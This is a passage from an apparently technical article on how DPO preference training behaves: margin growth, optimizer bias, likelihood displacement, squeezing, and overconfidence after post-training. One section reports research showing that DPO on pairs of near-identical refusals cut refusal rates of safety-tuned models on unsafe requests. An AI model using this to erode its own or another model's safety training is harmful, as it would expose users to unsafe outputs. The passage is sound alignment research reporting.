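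The reported values of 14.58 and 11.33 cannot be right as defined. The eigenvalue λ is the largest sum of squared margins that any direction of length one can produce over all the pairs. The maximum-margin direction gives each of the n pairs a margin of at least γ, so λ is at least nγ², and the ratio λ/γ² is at least n. With 100 pairs, the bound can never fall below 100. The same argument applies to the version that Sasaki and Sato evaluate, which replaces γ with the smallest margin along the direction that training reached. The inequality is true, but it can't limit the number of support pairs to less than the total number of pairs. The reported values must come from a different eigenvalue or a different margin.

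Nothing else in the theory requires the number of support pairs to be small. If all the gradient features were perpendicular to one another and equally long, the maximum-margin direction would weight them equally and every pair would be a support pair. Finding out whether a few pairs dominate DPO requires measurement.

### How concentrated the gradient becomes

Sasaki and Sato measured the accumulated weights Aᵢ directly, which requires only the margins during training. They trained on 1,000 pairs and computed the share of the total weight held by the 10% of pairs with the largest weights, which would be 10% if all pairs had equal weight. They trained the GPT-2 models on HH-RLHF and the two larger models on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

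| Model | First measurement | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (epochs 1, 100, 1,000) | 10.9% | 28.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium (epochs 1, 100, 1,000) | 11.0% | 32.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (epochs 1, 2, 3) | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (epochs 1, 2, 3) | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

The larger models got as far in three epochs as GPT-2 did in 1,000. Three epochs is a realistic length for preference training, unlike 1,000. Model size may not explain the faster progress, since the datasets also differ.

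These figures are good evidence that easy pairs drop out and that a minority of pairs supplies much of the gradient weight, but they are weaker evidence for the lemma. In every model except Llama, the other 90% of pairs still held more than half of the total at the end. A pair that the model still ranks wrongly also has a gradient weight above one half, so it can accumulate weight without being a support pair. The lemma is about the direction of the model's weights, and Sasaki and Sato did not compute the maximum-margin direction to compare it with the one training found.

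### Other optimizers, other directions

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent, but most people train language models with Adam, and a growing number use Muon. Both optimizers change the direction the weights converge to.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for linear models trained by steepest descent, which takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for its size, as measured by a chosen norm. With the exponential loss and suitable step sizes, steepest descent maximizes the smallest margin relative to the length of the weights in that same norm. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean (ℓ₂) norm. Sign descent uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest entry, and it moves every weight by the same amount, with only the sign of the gradient setting the direction. For a single pair with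 features (3, 1), gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1), while sign descent moves them along (1, 1), giving the weaker feature as much weight as the stronger one.

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to plus or minus one, so Adam resembles sign descent. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not reach the Euclidean maximum-margin direction on a small dataset, even after two million epochs. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam favors the ℓ∞ margin in a class of deep networks if the learning rate decays fast enough. They assume that the weights converge in direction, and leave out the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

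Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the update's singular directions, the axes along which a matrix stretches its input, but makes all the stretching factors equal. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest stretching factor. If a single example's feature matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent keeps that 2-to-1 ratio in the weights, while idealized Muon makes the two entries equal. Gronich and Vardi trained small networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. As their theory predicts, normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon reached the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins.

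The learning-rate schedule matters as much as the optimizer. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam with constant or slowly decaying rates, which are closer to ordinary practice. They prove that Adam with a constant rate does not maximize the margin in any fixed norm for deep linear networks with more than two layers. This happens because Adam's running average of squared gradients decays slowly, while the loss falls so fast late in training that the average consists mostly of old, larger gradients. The relative sizes of this average across the weights then stop changing, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed scaling for each weight. Early gradients set that scaling, so two runs on the same data can end in different directions if they start from different weights.

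Small implementation details can change which solution training approaches. In practice, Muon approximates its equalizing step with five rounds of a polynomial, after dividing the gradient by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for linear classification, this version converges to the same direction as plain gradient descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the division no longer normalizes it, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient.

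A preference-training run probably ends long before its gradients get that small. If so, the constant determines where the weights would point after infinite training but has almost no effect on the model developers get, which depends more on the bias during training. *Watch Your Step* supports this with an experiment on Adam. With the usual constant of 10⁻⁸, the margins stayed close to those of runs without it through most of training and diverged only late, in runs that continued to a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or a million steps.

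### Why normalized steps widen margins faster

Gradient descent slows down, as in the two-response calculation, because its steps shrink with the gradient. An optimizer that divides the gradient by its size doesn't slow down in this way. If every step has length η and points in the maximum-margin direction, each step adds ηγ to the smallest margin, where γ is again the smallest margin per unit of weight length. The smallest margin then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

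If γ is 1, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches a margin of about 9 after 10,000 steps. In the same number of steps, normalized steps of length 1/√t reach about 200, and normalized steps with a constant length of 0.1 reach 1,000. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio gaps are ten times as large as these margins.

Nacson and colleagues analyzed the middle case for the exponential loss. After t steps, the gap between the margin per unit of weight length and its largest possible value shrinks like log t/√t, compared with 1/log t for plain gradient descent. Ignoring constant factors, the gap after a million steps is 0.014 with normalization and 0.072 without it. With normalization, the margins become extreme sooner and the direction also settles sooner.

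Adam also normalizes its updates, and *Watch Your Step* gives the rate at which the margin grows under it. For networks of more than one layer trained with a constant learning rate, the negative logarithm of the loss eventually rises by half of −log β₂ per step, where β₂ is the decay factor for the average of squared gradients. The smallest margin rises at the same rate. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, that is 0.0005 per step, or 1 every 2,000 steps, whatever the learning rate. Between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the margin would grow by 5, compared with 0.7 under gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi confirmed the predicted slope in three-layer networks trained on 1,024 images of digits down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰. The formula describes the very end of training, which a DPO run may never reach.

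Margins in DPO itself may also grow faster than logarithmically. When Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs, the average difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses was 11.7 nats after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. The difference grew by about 21 nats per tenfold increase in training up to epoch 100, and by about 75 nats over the next tenfold increase. Under gradient descent with a fixed step size, these gains should be equal once margins are large. Either the run had not yet reached the logarithmic phase in its first 100 epochs, or the optimizer was compensating for the shrinking gradient.

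### What carries over to real training runs

The theorem is about linear models and unlimited time. A DPO run has a transformer and perhaps a few thousand steps.

For nonlinear networks, the best results concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Plain feedforward networks without bias terms are an example. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the main results, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once gradient flow on such a network reaches a low enough loss, the loss goes to zero and the direction of the weights converges. The limit satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of a maximum-margin problem over all the weights. Those conditions guarantee an optimum in a linear model, but in a nonlinear network the limit may not be even a local optimum. The theorem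 therefore shows that training tends toward wide margins, but not that it finds the widest.

Transformers are not homogeneous. Their residual connections add a layer's input to its output, and the two parts scale differently when all the weights grow. In 2022, Vardi called the implicit bias of such networks poorly understood. Researchers have since made some progress on gradient descent, but *Watch Your Step* still lists Adam on non-homogeneous networks as future work. The claim that large language models drift toward a maximum-margin direction under DPO is therefore an inference from simpler models. The concentration of gradient weight in Llama and Mistral is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

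Linearizing the model avoids the problem of architecture, but the approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their starting point. That is plausible for fine-tuning, which usually moves the weights only a little from a well-trained start. The lemma, however, describes a limit in which the weights move infinitely far, so the approximation must fail before the limit is reached. The lemma can therefore describe a real run only if the direction gets close to its limit while the weights are still close to their start. This is doubtful for plain gradient descent, where the direction converges at a rate of 1/log t, but less doubtful for optimizers that normalize their steps.

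Short training runs weaken the bias but don't remove it. At the first step, every pair has a gradient weight of one half, so the update follows the average of all the gradient features. Support pairs gradually come to dominate the update as training continues. Vardi describes a result by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a large margin on most of the training data long before its direction converges, and that this is enough for good predictions on new data. A typical preference-trained model probably lies somewhere between the average direction and the maximum-margin one.

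Where the trained solution falls between the average direction and the maximum-margin direction matters most when labels are wrong. In the example with accuracy and length, the mislabelled pair barely affects the average direction but gets 40% of the weight in the maximum-margin direction. That calculation is exact for the linear model. For language models, the amplification of mislabelled pairs is only an inference, because no one knows how many of the pairs in the top 10% that Sasaki and Sato measured had wrong labels. They did not run the direct test, which would be to flip some labels on purpose and see whether those pairs end up in the top 10%.

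A wrong label may also do less damage than in the example, because a large model can often fit it through details that occur only in that pair, such as a name in the prompt. Suppose the mislabelled pair differs by ten units in a feature of its own instead of one unit in length. The maximum-margin solution then puts a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.2 on that feature, and the ranking of other pairs does not change. How far a wrong label spreads depends on how much its gradient feature overlaps with those of other prompts. Systematic errors, such as those from judges who favor longer answers, overlap a great deal, while an isolated error may remain a memorized exception with a very wide margin.

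## Where the probability goes as margins grow

The margin determines how the chosen and rejected responses compare, but not how likely the model is to produce either of them, as the earlier comparison of models A and B showed. The log-ratio gap is the chosen response's change in log-probability from the reference model, minus the rejected response's change. The chosen response's change is limited because no probability can exceed 1. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10, that response can add at most 2.3 nats to the gap. For the gap to grow without limit, the rejected response's probability must therefore approach zero, while the chosen response's probability may rise, stay level or fall.

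In practice, preference training often lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as it reduces the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Displacement comes from the weights that responses share. The form of the loss alone can't explain it, since the loss pushes the chosen and rejected log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength. If every response had its own logit, a step on one pair would raise the chosen logit, lower the rejected one and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response could only gain probability.

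### Entangled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small training step does to each response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A DPO step on that pair moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so to first order

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w|x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l|x) \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

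where C is the step size times βσ(−βh). Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap always widens. But each response's change also depends on the other's gradient, through the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

The chosen response's probability rises and the rejected response's falls only if the inner product of their gradients is smaller than both gradients' squared lengths. If the inner product lies between the two squared lengths, both probabilities move in the same direction. They fall if the rejected response's gradient is longer and rise if the chosen response's gradient is longer.

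If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, their inner product is 1.6. The chosen log-probability then changes by −0.6C and the rejected one by −2.4C, so the gap grows by 1.8C even though both responses become less likely. The chosen response would become more likely if the cosine were below 0.5, and it could not become less likely at any cosine if the gradients had equal length.

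Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen response's. One likely reason is that unlikely tokens have longer gradients. The squared length of the gradient at the logits is at most 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.9, but about 1 or more for a token with a probability near zero. So as training lowers the rejected response's probability, its gradient tends to lengthen, which makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to fall too.

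In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities on held-out examples both ended higher in one run and both ended lower in another, although the margin grew in each. A joint rise is a problem in safety training, where the goal may be to stop the model from ever producing the rejected response.

Their theory also predicts, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. The formulas cover only one small step on one pair, so they leave out the effects of the other pairs in the dataset.

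### Similar representations

Razin and colleagues traced the overlap to how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two.

When responses are a single token long, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points the same way as that difference, including tokens outside the pair.

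A one-dimensional case shows how this can favor an opposite answer. Let the unembeddings be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, toward "Yes". Suppose the probabilities start at 0.90 for "No" and 0.05 for each of the others. After a move of 2 units, they are 0.75 for "Yes", 0.25 for "No" and 0.002 for "Never". The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats, as the loss requires. In a real model, training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's probability, so that probability falls only if the effect of the overlap outweighs this gain.

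Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. They repeated each test with ten different prompts.

| Model | Trained preference | Fall in chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
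| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no" and "never" |

(Largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs. Variants differ in capitalization or a leading space.)

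The size of the fall doesn't reliably show how much damage it does. Llama's "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but mostly to other ways of writing "yes". The opposite answers gained probability when the two trained tokens were close in meaning. Each run used one prompt and one-token responses, so the experiment also rules out two earlier explanations, that displacement needs many training examples or that it needs long responses. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern without the initial fine-tuning.

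For longer responses, they derived a score from the hidden embeddings. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, but uses sums of embeddings instead of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. The score is an approximation because some coefficients vary during training, and Razin and colleagues set them all to 1 after finding that most are positive.

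To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Neither the number of edits separating two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the losses. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all hidden embeddings have positive inner products and a longer rejected response adds more of them to the score.

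### The squeezing effect

Even without any similarity between the two responses, pushing one of them down can concentrate the distribution. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, when training only pushes down a rejected token y. With a step of size s, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i \;\text{ for } i\neq y, \qquad \Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y).$$

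Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these tokens always gains probability, while less likely ones may lose it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

The table applies the formula to four tokens with s = 1. In the last column, training also pushes C up with the same strength.

| Token | Start | Push D down, 1 step | Push D down, 3 steps | Push A down, 1 step | Push C up and D down, 3 steps |
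|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.258 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.013 | 0.113 | 0.667 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.00006 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |

Token D starts with a probability of only 0.01, yet one training step that pushes it down raises A's probability by 0.10. Almost all of that increase comes from B and C, which training didn't target. After three steps, A has 95% of the probability. If training instead pushes down A, the most likely token, every other token's probability rises.

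The squeezing disappears in the last column. Pushing C up and D down equally leaves every other logit unchanged, so C takes probability from A and B. This limits what the formula can explain about DPO, which always pushes both ways. The two pushes cancel in the other logits only when they act on the same context. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the upward push no longer exactly offsets the downward one. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work, so the evidence for squeezing in language models is experimental.

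Researchers trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. During training, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text. Under DPO, all of these probabilities eventually fell, and those of the rephrased chosen responses fell faster than those of the chosen responses themselves.

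One way to find the missing probability is to go through the chosen response token by token and add up the log-probability of whichever next token the model ranks highest. Over eight epochs, this total rose from −113 to −63. The model was putting more probability on its top-ranked tokens, whether or not they belonged to a good response.

Ren and Sutherland also tested the cause by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO would push down text that was already likely under the model. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, and the top-ranked tokens gained less probability.

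After four epochs of DPO, the modified model's answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Before DPO, they won only 47% with either judge. These win rates exclude degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, which were less common in the modified model.

DPO's gradient weight shrinks once a pair has a large margin, which should protect against squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, concludes that this protection is often too weak. When the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that already has low probability under the model, the loss is small but the push to lower that probability further can remain large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and derives a score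 for spotting harmful tokens before each update.

### Where the training responses come from

If pushing down unlikely text causes the trouble, DPO should work better on responses that the model is likely to write, which researchers call on-policy data. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *3D-Properties* on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. For on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers from the model being trained. For off-policy pairs, the chosen response was the dataset's solution and the rejected one came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B.

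| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

(Share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave the top score.)

Both models performed best with fully on-policy data, which also produced the slowest drop in the probability of rejected responses. In the 13B model, off-policy rejected responses hurt performance most, as squeezing predicts. The 33B model doesn't fit that pattern, because it did better with fully off-policy data than with either mixture. The sources also differ in quality and style, so likelihood may not be the only cause.

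Yan and colleagues attribute three properties to DPO: the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, learning degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses onto unseen responses. They reproduced all three in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely as probability moved to the two responses that appeared in no preference pair.

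The accompanying proof is less convincing. Yan and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected response becomes very large as its probability approaches zero. But a model's weights act on logits, and the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. Their comparison with reward models has the same flaw. They say reward models avoid the problem because the gradients with respect to the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients with respect to its implied rewards are balanced in the same way. A separate reward model differs because changing a reward does not directly take probability from any response.

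### Optima that abandon the training responses

These mechanisms describe how training proceeds, while Fisch and colleagues studied where it can end. In their model with one free parameter per response and no repeated responses, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. The rest of the probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the training data.

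Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.10 each, and the trained model gives the chosen one $10^{-6}$ and the rejected one $10^{-30}$. At β = 0.1, the gap between their log-probabilities is 55 nats and the loss is 0.004, although the model almost never writes either response.

Training does not necessarily reach these degenerate optima. In the same model, gradient descent from the reference raises the parameters of chosen responses, lowers those of rejected responses and leaves the rest unchanged, so the chosen responses together end up with nearly all the probability. Training can reach a degenerate optimum only if several responses share parameters.

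Fisch and colleagues give such a case using a bag-of-words model, which has one parameter per word and ignores word order. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "clear", "vague" and "answer", all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "good clear answer" and the rejected one is "good vague answer". The words they share cancel out of the gap, so training raises the parameter for "clear", lowers the one for "vague" and leaves the other two unchanged.

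The probability of the chosen response starts at 1.6% and peaks at 2.2%, when the gap is 1.4 nats. Then it falls, because "clear" takes probability from the response's other two words. At a gap of 6 nats, the chosen response has a probability of 0.19%, while "clear clear clear" has 75%.

Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that probability moves toward sequences that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. They also prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training, though the probability itself can rise for a while, as it does here. The decline is faster when the two responses are more alike, so stopping early enough to protect similar pairs may leave pairs whose responses differ more undertrained.

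Unlike a bag-of-words model, a transformer can raise the probability of "clear" after "good" without raising it everywhere, so the danger is smaller for a transformer than in the example.

### Rebalancing the two pushes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turn the entanglement condition into a test that covers many training objectives. They write each objective's update as a push of strength $d_w$ on the chosen response and $d_l$ against the rejected one. If the cosine ρ between the two gradients is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise when

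$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

This range is called the disentanglement band. For gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band in this example, so both responses lose probability. The band narrows as the cosine approaches 1.

The proposed remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes so that their ratio equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, that ratio is 2, so the probability of the chosen response now rises while that of the rejected one falls. To save computation, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the last layer and smooths them over training steps.

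On models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B, calibrated runs suppressed the rejected response while preserving the chosen one more often than uncalibrated runs did. Objectives with separate terms for the two responses often did this without calibration, but one of them, DDRO, did not on Pythia-2.8B.

The effect on benchmark scores is less clear. Calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The large gain on Mistral seems to come from repairing a failed run. The uncalibrated Mistral model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of science questions on which guessing among four options would score about 25%. An uncalibrated model trained with DDRO had identical scores on ARC and two other benchmarks. Several other objectives averaged about 36 on Mistral without calibration. As of 2026, researchers can predict and often prevent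 displacement, but preventing it brings little measurable benefit when the original run had not failed.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

The chosen response's probability should sometimes fall. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best response, and the middle one falls from 33% to 0.005%. If the preference pair contains only the two worse responses, both should lose probability. But the DPO loss on that pair contains no information about the best response, so it doesn't direct the lost probability there.

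The probability of one exact long response also matters little in itself. A response with a log-probability of −100 will practically never appear, and neither will one at −150. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement there is often benign. Ren and Sutherland's results support this. After four epochs of DPO in their ordinary pipeline, every response they tracked had lost probability, yet judges preferred the model to its pre-DPO version in 67% and 64% of comparisons.

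Displacement is more worrying when the chosen response is close to ideal and few alternatives are as good. Yuan and colleagues give as examples correct mathematical solutions, working code, and answers from a stronger model that a smaller model is meant to imitate. The probability may also move to a wrong answer, which can add to overconfidence.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated serious harm in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a second reward model ranked them. Training on these pairs pushed down the probability of one refusal in favor of a very similar one, much as in the "No" and "Never"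 experiment.

The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models began to comply with requests they had refused before training, even though the refusal was the preferred response in every training pair of a refusal and a harmful answer.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that rewards the chosen response's likelihood. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled responses from a variety of models caused no displacement either. The damage therefore came from the kind of pairs in the data, and pairs of two refusals alone were enough to cause it.

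## From wide margins to overconfident answers

Language models are usually more overconfident about facts after post-training (all the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage) than before it. Growing preference margins are one possible cause. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that DPO adds overconfidence beyond what the rest of post-training adds, and that it does so because margins grow.

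### Confident errors in five model families

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions their developers released for chat. The 22,267 factual questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. The paper mainly counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. It also computed the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

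| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong share of confident answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% to 25% | 0.097 to 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% to 26% | 0.042 to 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% to 11% | 0.018 to 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% to 11% | 0.017 to 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% to 23% | 0.066 to 0.371 |

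(The last two columns go from the base model to the tuned one.)

Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, while confident correct answers rose by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.6. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were real.

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole answer. At a score of 0.95, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.86, while a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.21.

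The exact multiples are also uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold, from 92 to 924, in a test of prompt formats. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main comparison but rises from about 36% to 48% in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors rise steeply in every version, so the direction of the effect is clear.

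### Chat format and trained weights

The tuned models answered through a chat template, the markup that shows which text is the user's and which is the assistant's, but the base models did not. To separate the effect of this format from the effect of the weights, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a bare question-and-answer prompt.

| Model | Base | Tuned, bare prompt | Tuned, chat template |
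|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

(Number of confident errors.)

They conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but that depends on how one measures it. Removing the template eliminates 49% of the added errors in Mistral, 66% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The weights look more important when the effects are expressed as multiples. They multiply the error count by 13.7 in Mistral, 4.1 in Qwen and 6.0 in Llama, and the template multiplies it by a further 1.9, 2.4 and 5.9. The control is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare prompt lacked.

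*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using the same plain prompt for the base and tuned versions of six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the average calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models and 0.220 for the tuned models with a chat template. The change in weights accounts for 83% of the total increase here. The template may matter less on MMLU because the answer is a single letter, with no room for conversational wording.

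Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another effect of format, which they call ownership bias. They showed tuned models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the model chose a phrase such as "very high". Training may have created this bias, but the weights are identical in both conditions, so the size of a preference margin cannot explain the difference.

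### How much each training stage adds

The trained weights reflect every stage of post-training, not just DPO. Two model families have public intermediate checkpoints, which make it possible to examine the stages separately. Both start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations and continue with DPO. One of them, Tülu 3, adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct.

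| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers | First-token entropy | Top-two gap | Tokens per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 1.26 | 2.6 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 1.47 | 3.3 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 1.78 | 3.5 |
| Tülu 3, after RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | 2.02 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B base | 186 | 6% | 3.15 | 1.59 | 3.2 |
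| Mistral SFT | 13 | 14% | 1.98 | 1.47 | 12.5 |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 655 | 17% | 0.70 | 3.85 | 40.9 |

The top-two gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits at the first token of the answer. It differs from the log-ratio gap h, which compares two whole responses in a training pair. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

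In Tülu 3, SFT added 195 confident errors, DPO 363 and RLVR 231. SFT caused the largest proportional increase, multiplying the number of errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. Neither SFT nor RLVR uses DPO's loss, yet together they added 54% of the new errors. RLVR can cause overconfidence in its own way because, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out, a correct-or-incorrect reward gives a confident wrong guess the same score as an abstention.

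The Mistral sequence is harder to interpret because the answers grew longer. SFT models answer in sentences, and the many ways to word a sentence lower the average token probability. This probably explains the drop to 13 confident errors. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model makes more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). After DPO, wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, and 655 of them still scored at least 0.95. DPO evidently made the wording far more predictable, but most of those tokens are wording, so the score is a poor measure of confidence in the fact itself.

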